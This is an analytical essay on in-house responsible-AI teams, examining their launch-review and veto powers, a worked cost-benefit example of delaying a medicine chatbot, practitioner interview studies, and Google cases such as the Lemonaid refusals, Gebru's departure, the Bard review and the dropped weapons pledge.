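# Responsible AI teams inside companies: what they can stop, and what independent commitments would add

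## What a responsible-AI team does and what power it can have

A responsible-AI team works to find and reduce the harms that its own company's artificial intelligence might cause. Companies give these teams various names, including ethics, responsibility, safety and preparedness, and staff them with engineers, designers, researchers and policy analysts. Some teams have the authority to delay a product and others can only write a memo about it, but all of them review products that their employer profits from.

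Responsible AI teams spread at about the time that companies began to publish ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19, one more than government agencies. Google published seven principles in June 2018, calling them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. More than 4,000 employees had already signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to develop AI that would assess drone footage, and Digital Trends reported that Google agreed not to renew the contract. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people doing responsible AI work and also take 2018 as the year when most technology companies became active in it. The early studies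 often describe individuals who took up the work on their own initiative, while those from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs.

A responsible-AI team's work includes research into how a system could hurt people and how to prevent it. Microsoft's ethics and society team did this research and also advised product teams, until the company cut it in early 2023 (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Responsible-AI teams also write the rules that product teams must follow. At Microsoft, a separate Office of Responsible AI does this. Some developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each level.

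Launch review is the internal check that a product or model goes through before release, and it is where a team can most directly change or stop something. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, almost fifty a week, and more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", the company's term for higher-risk cases. At that pace most reviews are presumably routine, and a team's power is visible in the few where somebody disagrees.

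### One launch, from first review to release

Suppose a company is building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and has announced a release date ten weeks away. The product team files a description of who will use the chatbot, which model it runs on, and what data it keeps. Reviewers on the responsible-AI team read the description and list what could go wrong. The chatbot might recommend a wrong dose, mishandle a user who talks of suicide, or reveal one person's health questions to another. At this stage the team can only inform, because the product manager who receives the list is free to ignore it.

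Testing comes next. A red team, meaning people who attack a system on purpose to find its failures, holds 400 long conversations with the chatbot. In six of them it recommends a dangerous dose after the user has insisted. The reviewers now advise: the chatbot should check every dose against a pharmacy database, which would push the release back by four weeks. The product manager agrees to add a warning message and turns down the delay. (The order of work is realistic. Microsoft describes mapping risks, red teaming, adding safeguards and then launching a preview for Browse with Copilot, a feature through which an AI performs tasks on the web.)

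If reviewers think a warning is not enough, they can escalate the disagreement to someone above the product manager. Whom they reach depends on their reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's budget, pay and tasks. The appeal is unlikely to succeed if the reviewers and the product team answer to the same vice-president, and that vice-president has promised the launch to investors. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that an ethics board, their term for any group a company sets up to promote its ethical behaviour, can reduce risk more easily if it has a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to a risk committee. Companies can also change reporting lines. In August 2026 Google was about to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's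 lobbying, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). People inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

Suppose, finally, that the company's rules give the head of the team a veto, the right to stop a release until a named superior overrules the decision. The head of the team uses it to stop the chatbot's launch. The chief executive can still override the reviewers, that is, go ahead despite their advice or veto, so the reviewers are not in charge. But the chatbot now stays unreleased until a senior person signs for the release, whereas without the veto it would go out on the announced date unless a senior person stepped in.

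The chief executive approves the launch, and the chatbot comes out on schedule with its warning message, first as a preview for a small group and then for everyone. The reviewers still read incident reports and can inform and advise, but fixing a problem now means interrupting a product that people use. The review may even have made matters slightly worse. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly when they rely on a board to do it.

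### What the delay is worth, and to whom

A careful chief executive could have made the same decision. Suppose the four weeks would cost the company $40 million, and the database check would cut the chance of serious harm from 5% to 2.5%. If the harm happens, the company loses $100 million. Patients, their families and hospitals lose another $2 billion, which the company doesn't have to pay.

The delay lowers the chance of harm by 2.5 percentage points. If the harm would cost the company $100 million and outsiders $2 billion, the delay's expected benefit is $2.5 million for the company and $50 million for outsiders.

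| Whose losses count | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's alone | $2.5 million | $40 million | −$37.5 million |
| Everyone's | $52.5 million | $40 million | +$12.5 million |

The delay would benefit people overall but lose the company money, even if the reviewers were right about the risk and persuaded every manager of it. The company's interests can also affect what reviewers look for. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, class many AI ethics teams as "first party" auditors, who check their own company's products. They argue that internal audits put the concerns of regulators and customers first, mainly to limit liability. For example, a maker of policing software puts the concerns of the police who use it before those of people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

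Liability would make the company count outsiders' losses to the extent that courts made it pay for them. For the delay to break even, the company would have to stand to lose $1.6 billion ($40 million divided by 0.025), so courts would have to make it pay at least $1.5 billion, or three-quarters, of the outsiders' $2 billion in losses.

A binding commitment changes the calculation by adding a financial penalty for early release. Suppose the company had signed a contract not to launch over its reviewers' veto. Waiting would cost less than launching only if the penalty exceeded $37.5 million, so with a $10 million penalty the company would launch and pay. If it expected to escape the penalty half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $75 million. Schuett and colleagues point out that even a board with legally binding powers cannot force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence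 is liability under the contract.

The example leaves out damage to the company's reputation. A scandal could drive customers away, but only if the harm occurs, so that loss alone would have to reach $1.5 billion before the delay made financial sense for the company. Staff may quit over the override whether or not anyone gets hurt, so their departures would need to cost the company only $37.5 million. Schuett and colleagues list resignations, open letters, bad publicity and shareholder campaigns among the pressures that can make a company follow a decision it could legally ignore. The Project Maven letter suggests that staff pressure sometimes works. The example also leaves out some reasons to launch. During the four-week delay, patients would go without good answers they would otherwise have received, and a rival might release something worse. However, sales that go to a rival are a loss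 to the company but not to society as a whole, so the cost of waiting to society could be below $40 million.

The 5% chance of harm is also a guess. With these losses, if the original chance is below about 3.8%, the delay isn't worthwhile even when everyone's losses are counted. No one can tell from six bad answers in 400 test conversations whether the real chance is 3% or 5%. Whoever makes the estimate therefore has a large say in whether the launch is delayed, so it matters whether that person's job depends on the launch.

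### Teams, commitments and outside oversight

An internal team, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gets its authority from senior managers, who can withdraw it. A company can also make an explicit commitment, which is a published statement of what it will or will not do that is specific enough for an outsider to say that the company broke it. Google's 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons is an example. The first of Google's seven AI principles, "Be socially beneficial", is too vague to count because a company can say that of almost any product.

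Many explicit commitments leave the judgment to the company. Google's 2018 list rules out technologies likely to cause overall harm, except where Google believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire for AI developers, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. An outsider could perhaps tell whether work had paused, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation.

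An independent commitment is an explicit one that the managers it restrains cannot change, waive or judge on their own. The usual example is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding powers. The Oversight Board does not rule on the release of AI models.

External oversight means checks by people whom the company neither employs nor can dismiss, such as regulators, courts and outside evaluators. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration auditing a medical AI tool before it goes on the market. A consultant on the company's payroll does not qualify. Raji and colleagues observe that when a company picks and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal audit. Truly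 external reviewers, however, often arrive late. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that an audit after release can delay repairs and let harmful effects spread. The medicine chatbot's internal team, by contrast, was involved from the first week.

Decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not follow it in its daily work, can happen under all four arrangements.

### Five questions to ask of any reviewer

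Job titles and policy documents say little about power. The answers to these questions say more:

1. Who appoints and dismisses the reviewers?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see?
4. May they publish?
5. Does their "no" hold, and who can override it?

Employees are poorly protected against dismissal. Schuett and colleagues note that senior management can disband an internal board at will, and that its members have less protection when they argue for unwelcome measures. They propose that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Job security also has a drawback, because reviewers who stay for a long time can become lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with firms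 they had inspected before, although familiarity also brings expertise.

The strongest evidence is about pay and comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firms paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. These auditors were outside contractors, so the findings apply to a company's own staff only by analogy. But employees depend on one company for their whole salary, so there is little reason to expect them to have more freedom than the auditors did.

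Insiders have better access to information than outsiders do. They know the company's habits and whom to ask, whereas an outside board relies on public information and what the company decides to share. Schuett and colleagues point out that the company can withhold documents, send them late or hide the important page in a long file. Raji and colleagues cite a study of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

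A company may restrict who learns what its reviewers find. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA, handled the publicity about the results itself, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them. Reviewers who aren't allowed to publish also lose most of the informal pressure they could put on a company to reconsider, because neither the public nor shareholders learn that they objected.

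Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal ethics board's decisions legally binding, because the board is part of the company. A separate ethics board can have a contract with the company, but the contract still has to say who may override the board and how. One option they mention is to let the company's directors override a decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached. In the invented launch, the chief executive overrode the "no" alone and didn't have to explain why to anyone outside the company.

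## What studies of practitioners found

Most of what researchers know about responsible-AI work comes from asking the people who do it. Deng and colleagues have assembled the broadest collection of these studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases, ran narrower searches in collections such as PubMed and Web of Science, and then followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. They included only peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry and excluded papers that only proposed a tool.

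The resulting 161 papers run from 2019 to August 2025, with two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Interviews are the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 use surveys and 26 use workshops, and some papers combine methods.

### More formal work, still a low priority

In the early papers, responsible-AI work depended partly on luck. Developers came across biases "by happenstance" or looked into them after "water cooler conversations". Some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful biases. Papers from 2023 onwards describe mandatory checklists, internal audits, steering committees and regular fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats groups of people differently. Some employers now include good documentation in performance targets. Some of the better evidence for the change comes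 from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Companies assign software engineers to core model development first, and evaluations have to fit the product team's timetable. Practitioners in two recent studies said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial tests for bias. Leaders often object when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and startups find it even harder to prioritize.

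Across more than 120 papers, even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lack the training for it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify the model.

These findings are consistent, because a company can hire specialists and require reviews without letting the results delay anything. Deng and colleagues report that review boards for algorithms are still rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the main development process. The count of 120 papers shows how often the problem comes up in research, but not how many companies have it or how many launches it affected.

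### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this gap between policy and practice in a 1977 paper on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applies Meyer and Rowan's theory to technology companies. According to the theory, an organisation under outside pressure adopts formal structures that make it look legitimate, while daily work goes on out of managers' sight and the goals stay too vague for anyone to show that the organisation has missed them. For example, a school principal can announce a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school can play down the test results that would show whether the policy helped pupils.

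Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. In the medicine chatbot example from the previous section, the first gap would have appeared if the company had required red teaming and nobody had done it. Instead, the red team held its 400 conversations, and the company launched without the safeguard that the reviewers wanted. This is the second gap, because the staff followed the policy but it did little to achieve its purpose. This kind of decoupling is harder for outsiders to detect, since the company can truthfully report that it carried out the tests. A count of completed reviews, like the one Microsoft publishes, cannot rule it out.

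Ali and colleagues think AI ethics work is likely to be disconnected from its goals, partly because its results are hard to measure. They do not conclude that the teams are purely for show. Their interviewees got some products changed, but success depended on who was on the product team and how well the ethics reviewer knew them.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI workers at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly, and one interviewee said everybody was happy to help. Getting a team to act on a recommendation was much harder, and the interviews point to three barriers.

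The most direct barrier is the launch schedule. Product managers control a project's time and money, while senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. A recommendation has a fair chance of being adopted if it fits the schedule, but meets resistance if it would delay the launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive and sometimes impossible. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them during the design phase. But early advice does not help with problems that appear late, which require someone senior to agree to a delay. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team".

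The second barrier is that companies reward what they can measure, such as revenue or monthly users, and few have a comparable measure for ethics. One interviewee, a PhD student, had interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement. In effect, the burden of proof fell on the people urging caution rather than those urging growth. Measurement was also a problem in fairness testing, where engineers would ask what score their model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often no law or company rule set one.

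Frequent reorganisations are the third barrier. Many software companies rearrange teams often, believing this helps them adapt quickly. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had already tried. Reorganisations especially hurt people who have no formal authority and rely on personal contacts. Before presenting his results, an interviewee called Dave (the names are pseudonyms) would find out who had the most influence on a product team, but that knowledge is much less useful once the team changes.

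Together, these conditions make it risky to object. If no rule requires the product team to wait, a reviewer who wants a delay must ask a senior manager to step in, and everyone knows who asked. If the manager agrees, colleagues miss a deadline that their promotions may depend on. The harm that the delay prevented doesn't appear in any metric, so the reviewer gets little credit. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, and he saw "no protections in place" for himself. Interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this risk, because their own experience of discrimination made them more likely to speak up.

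A few interviewees worked at companies with a formal review process. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve any product the assessment classed as sensitive. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement. It also puts less pressure on individuals, because sensitive products can't go ahead until the committee decides, so nobody has to volunteer to stop them.

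The sample is small and probably not typical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Separately, they asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. Six replies are too few to estimate how common this is, but they suggest that some teams are almost unknown to the people whose products they are supposed to review.

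### Product managers and the "fourteen times" figure

If product managers hold the power, as the ethics workers said, their view of their own role matters. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, most of them in the United States, Britain and Canada. The managers saw themselves as maintaining standards that senior leaders had set, not as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is ethical enough to ship. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with that question. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Schuett and colleagues feared that ethics boards could encourage the same assumption.

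The survey covered eight responsible-AI practices. Nearly 47% of respondents had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, 25% had audited generative AI tools, and 14% had done adversarial testing or red teaming. About 20% had done none of the eight. Smith and colleagues tested whether each practice was more common among respondents who reported leadership commitment, responsible-AI principles, a policy on generative AI, or clear incentives. They write in their abstract that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely".

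That phrase is based on an odds ratio of 14.44 for having a generative AI policy. The ratio compares the odds that a respondent had done adversarial testing where the employer had such a policy with the odds at a baseline workplace, which the paper describes as having none of the favourable conditions. The ratios for leadership and principles are much smaller.

| Condition the respondent reported | Smallest odds ratio across the eight practices | Largest odds ratio |
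|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible-AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking responsible-AI training) |
| Generative AI policy | 2.20 (auditing AI tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 14 rarely means "fourteen times more likely". If 2% of people at baseline workplaces did adversarial testing, a ratio of 14.44 would imply about 23% at workplaces with a policy, or eleven times as many. A baseline of 10% would imply about 62%, or six times as many.

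The estimate is also likely to be imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing. It does not show that writing a policy causes people to test. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce the policy and the testing together, as parts of one strategy. A more serious limitation for anyone interested in power is that the survey's eight practices do not include delaying a product, which the abstract lists as an action that needs organisational support.

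### Staff who think the process does not apply to them

Even a well-designed review depends on product staff taking it seriously. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates, offered training and coached people through the process. Data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One team filled them in after finishing the work, only to show clients it had complied. A data scientist whom the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project immediately said there were none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught staff to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe to them.

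They then tested a way to change this in a controlled study of 29 practitioners. Some read ordinary examples of AI harms, while others read "sticky stories", which a language model wrote to show surprising and severe harms that the participant's own system could cause. In a sample story, a maintenance algorithm gives low priority to a rarely used accessibility lift, and the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. Participants who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm.

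For *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (2026), Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They describe all participants as having "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that the engineers knew about possible harms but could not affect the outcome. Many engineers work far from the people who use their systems, and leaders reward speed. Companies leave ethical questions to tools and checkboxes, commercial pressure weakens motivation over time, and engineers have to make judgments they have no training for. One participant considered all the concerns valid but said, "I think none of them get raised." The researchers conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem.

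The studies may disagree partly because their methods differ. People who agree to an interview about ethics have a reason to sound concerned, whereas Nahar and colleagues also watched staff at work. But they watched only one organisation, and they did not test whether participants who listed more harms could do anything about them. In the medicine chatbot example, the reviewers had already identified the dangerous doses, and a longer list of harms would not have changed the chief executive's decision. Better engagement therefore helps most where managers will act on what staff find.

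### Red teams under pressure to lose

Red teaming might be harder to ignore than a template, since a successful attack shows that a system can fail, but a serious finding means expensive rework when testing starts late. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes started just before public release.

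One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the "blue team", the staff defending the system, should win to avoid trouble later. Another had worked on weather prediction software, where his team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders had no way to fix this weakness in the basic design. Managers at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for promotion, but he said they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

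These testers had little standing to resist. One government project set six junior testers against seventeen senior engineers, and another project's red team consisted of four part-time interns. The person who hinted that the testers should lose was also their boss, so their accounts are relevant to the questions of who pays reviewers and whether a reviewer's refusal stands.

More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers, so the study provides little evidence of how common such orders are. It does suggest that testing and launch dates also conflict at companies outside the United States.

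### Regulation as an argument inside the company

Staff who cannot order a delay must persuade someone who can. According to Deng and colleagues, they try to make responsible AI work easier for product teams, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, point to customers who want it, or cite current and future regulation. Some avoid the vocabulary of ethics. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely says "fairness" to a product team and instead offers to help it make a better product. That approach works only when the safer product is also better commercially.

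A reviewer has a stronger argument when a law supports the objection. Legal and compliance departments already have the attention of senior managers, so a reviewer who can point to a rule gains powerful allies. The reviewer has to show only that the rule applies, which is usually easier than proving that harm will occur. A legal standard can also give engineers the threshold they keep asking for, and it makes an objection less personal because the reviewer is passing on a requirement. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work more seriously, particularly if it carried fines. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the same interviews, adds that government could protect ethics workers directly.

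The argument can work before a law exists. In the medicine chatbot example, the four-week delay would leave the company $37.5 million worse off. Suppose its managers see a one-in-four chance of a law that will require the pharmacy database check, and that building the check now would avoid the cost of adding it later. If that later cost, including fines and lost sales, is more than $150 million, the expected saving is more than $37.5 million and the delay makes financial sense. Deng and colleagues found many papers in which the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create responsible-AI jobs and spend money on both.

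The findings on privacy offer some support for the idea that law directs attention. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, and Deng and colleagues connect this to existing privacy laws. Practitioners in several European countries also often said they had learned about responsible AI through the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law.

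But a company can satisfy a regulator without making its products much safer. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the "second least compliant" in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst offender. Another participant had tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand banned terms, a method that finds only the problems already on the list. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, and found that organisations in these regulated fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the expert staff to do it.

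There is an older precedent in American employment law. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman has shown that companies responded to vague anti-discrimination rules by setting up human resources procedures. Courts accepted the procedures as evidence of good faith, even where companies had not changed how they treated workers. For this reason, Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies how they acted on the risks they found, and to rely less on long reports and fixed templates.

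Uncertainty about future rules can also weaken the reviewers' position. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2025), Viganò, Hauser and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Switzerland or advised companies there, and held a workshop with 13 participants. Companies often had no dedicated budget for the work and little support from top management. Several interviewees did not know what Swiss law would require, and some found the EU's AI Act too vague for their industry. The researchers think this uncertainty may feed a "wait and see" attitude. A possible law probably helps a responsible-AI team most when managers expect it to pass and can tell what it will require.

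### How much the studies can show

These studies agree closely, but they share many weaknesses. Most rely on what people said about their own work, and only two of the 161 papers in the review used controlled experiments. People who feel ignored may be more willing to talk, and the people with the most to tell may be bound by non-disclosure agreements. Because the interview studies share these recruitment problems, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be.

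The studies also cover some places and companies much better than others. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The United States is the most studied country, though Deng and colleagues put its share of the papers at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Most of the papers concern older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work and the stakes may produce different problems.

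Some of the researchers have ties to the companies they study. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met its criteria. One of the four researchers behind the 2023 interviews with ethics workers worked at Google, which also funded the study of product managers. These ties can help researchers gain access and have not prevented unflattering results, but they could affect which questions researchers ask and which companies they name.

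The largest gap in this research is that none of the studies described here, including those in the review, measures whether a responsible-AI team made released products less harmful. Researchers have measured awareness, tool use, reported practices and time spent thinking about harms. Product outcomes are harder to study because a prevented harm leaves no incident to count and companies keep their launch records private. If a company gave reviewers a veto in some divisions a year before the others, researchers could compare how many launches the two groups of divisions changed or delayed, and how many serious incidents followed. The company would have to let researchers see its records and publish the results.

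## Google: reviewers whose managers and rules kept changing

Google's launch records are private, but executives, journalists and former staff have described enough individual decisions to show when its reviewers could stop something. The review process grew out of the AI Principles, which Google published in June 2018 under pressure from employees. Thousands had signed the letter against Project Maven, and *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens had resigned.

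### What the review committees stopped

By 2021 Google had reviewers at several levels. Jen Gennai led a Responsible Innovation team that checked products against the principles. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, ruled on cases for the whole company. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other businesses, had two committees of its own. Iced Tea examined general-purpose tools that Cloud might sell to many customers, and Lemonaid examined systems that one customer had asked for (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*).

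The best-documented refusal concerns credit scoring. In September 2020 Google Cloud considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. It expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year. Lemonaid, then a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project in October, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews, *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). The committee thought that a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. It also told sales staff to turn down all deals related to creditworthiness until research on bias had advanced.

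The review council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. Iced Tea then began reviewing a tool that had sorted photographs by expression since 2015. Google Cloud also declined to build a system that would judge how stressed callers were from their breathing and tone of voice, because the system might be biased by race or ethnicity.

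Google lost business by refusing these projects. But refusing them was easier than stopping the medicine chatbot described in the first section, because the credit and call-centre projects were only proposals with no launch date. Several committee members were managers, so a refusal already had some management support. The public accounts come from executives who ran or sat on the committees and could choose which cases to describe.

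### Two accounts of Timnit Gebru's departure

Google's Ethical AI team did research, and it clashed with management over what it could publish. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the team inside Google Research, whose scientists also built language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that training large language models uses a lot of energy, that nobody can properly check such large datasets for racist and sexist language, and that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google already used a language model in its search engine.

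In November 2020 a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had been consulted about the paper. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities in a message to an internal mailing list. In early December Google ended her employment.

Google's account came from Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research. He wrote to staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also thought the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean wrote that Gebru had said she would leave if Google did not meet her conditions, and that the company had therefore accepted her resignation.

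Gebru says that Google fired her. She had not resigned, but had offered to agree on a leaving date if the company refused her conditions. Google dismissed her immediately, saying that parts of her message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Colleagues said that many papers passed review with a day's notice or less, and that reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not gaps in the literature.

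In both accounts, managers told researchers to withdraw a paper and did not tell them who had judged it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, so the missing references were probably not a fatal flaw. It came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and Mitchell's disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told the researchers on another paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

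Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had used a script to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and the company had locked her account in January. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. Copying confidential files could be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, even an inconvenient critic, and the public evidence does not settle how much the copying and her criticism each mattered. Google had now lost both leaders of its best-known AI ethics team in under three months, and no one outside the company had any say in either decision.

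### The Bard review

Two years later, Google was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. Bloomberg later reported that Gennai had told colleagues in December 2022 that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still have to meet the full standard, but a score of 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Engineers in the interview studies had often asked for such a threshold, and Google set this one itself when it was most eager to launch.

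Google's answer to ChatGPT was a chatbot called Bard. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two members of Gennai's team had reviewed Bard that March and recommended against releasing it because they concluded it could make inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Bloomberg reported that other employees who tried Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that its advice on scuba diving could have led to serious injury or death.

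Gennai disputed this account. She told the New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business teams, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

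Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Seven weeks later it dropped the waiting list and made the chatbot available in more than 180 countries and territories.

The most serious allegation, that Gennai made the risks look smaller, rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check it without both versions of the document. But in her own explanation, Gennai called the launch an experiment, which meant that the reviewers could describe risks but had no standing to object to the release. Even a sincere manager who combines, corrects and shortens a team's findings can remove the sentence that would have forced senior leaders to respond to a "no". The company could have sent those leaders the reviewers' original recommendation alongside Gennai's version.

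### A pledge that Google could delete

The 2018 principles ended with a list of applications that Google would not pursue. It ruled out weapons, anything else made or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, credits the list with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But Google had left itself room to change the list, and stated in a later edition of its *AI Principles* that "this list may evolve".

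Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. In the new version of its *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also allows work "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". An outsider could have cited a weapon as evidence that Google had broken the old promise, but under the new text Google decides how much oversight is appropriate and whether the benefits are large enough.

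James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, announced the change on Google's blog in *Responsible AI* (2025). They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless people and organisations used. They also described global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025) and argued that democracies should lead.

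Hassabis later told an interviewer that Google's principles had not changed, because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text did contain that test, but it also listed things Google would not do, and the revision removed that list. Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. There is a reasonable case for revising a rule after seven years in a fast-moving field, but Google could do so without anyone else's consent, so its explicit commitment was never independent.

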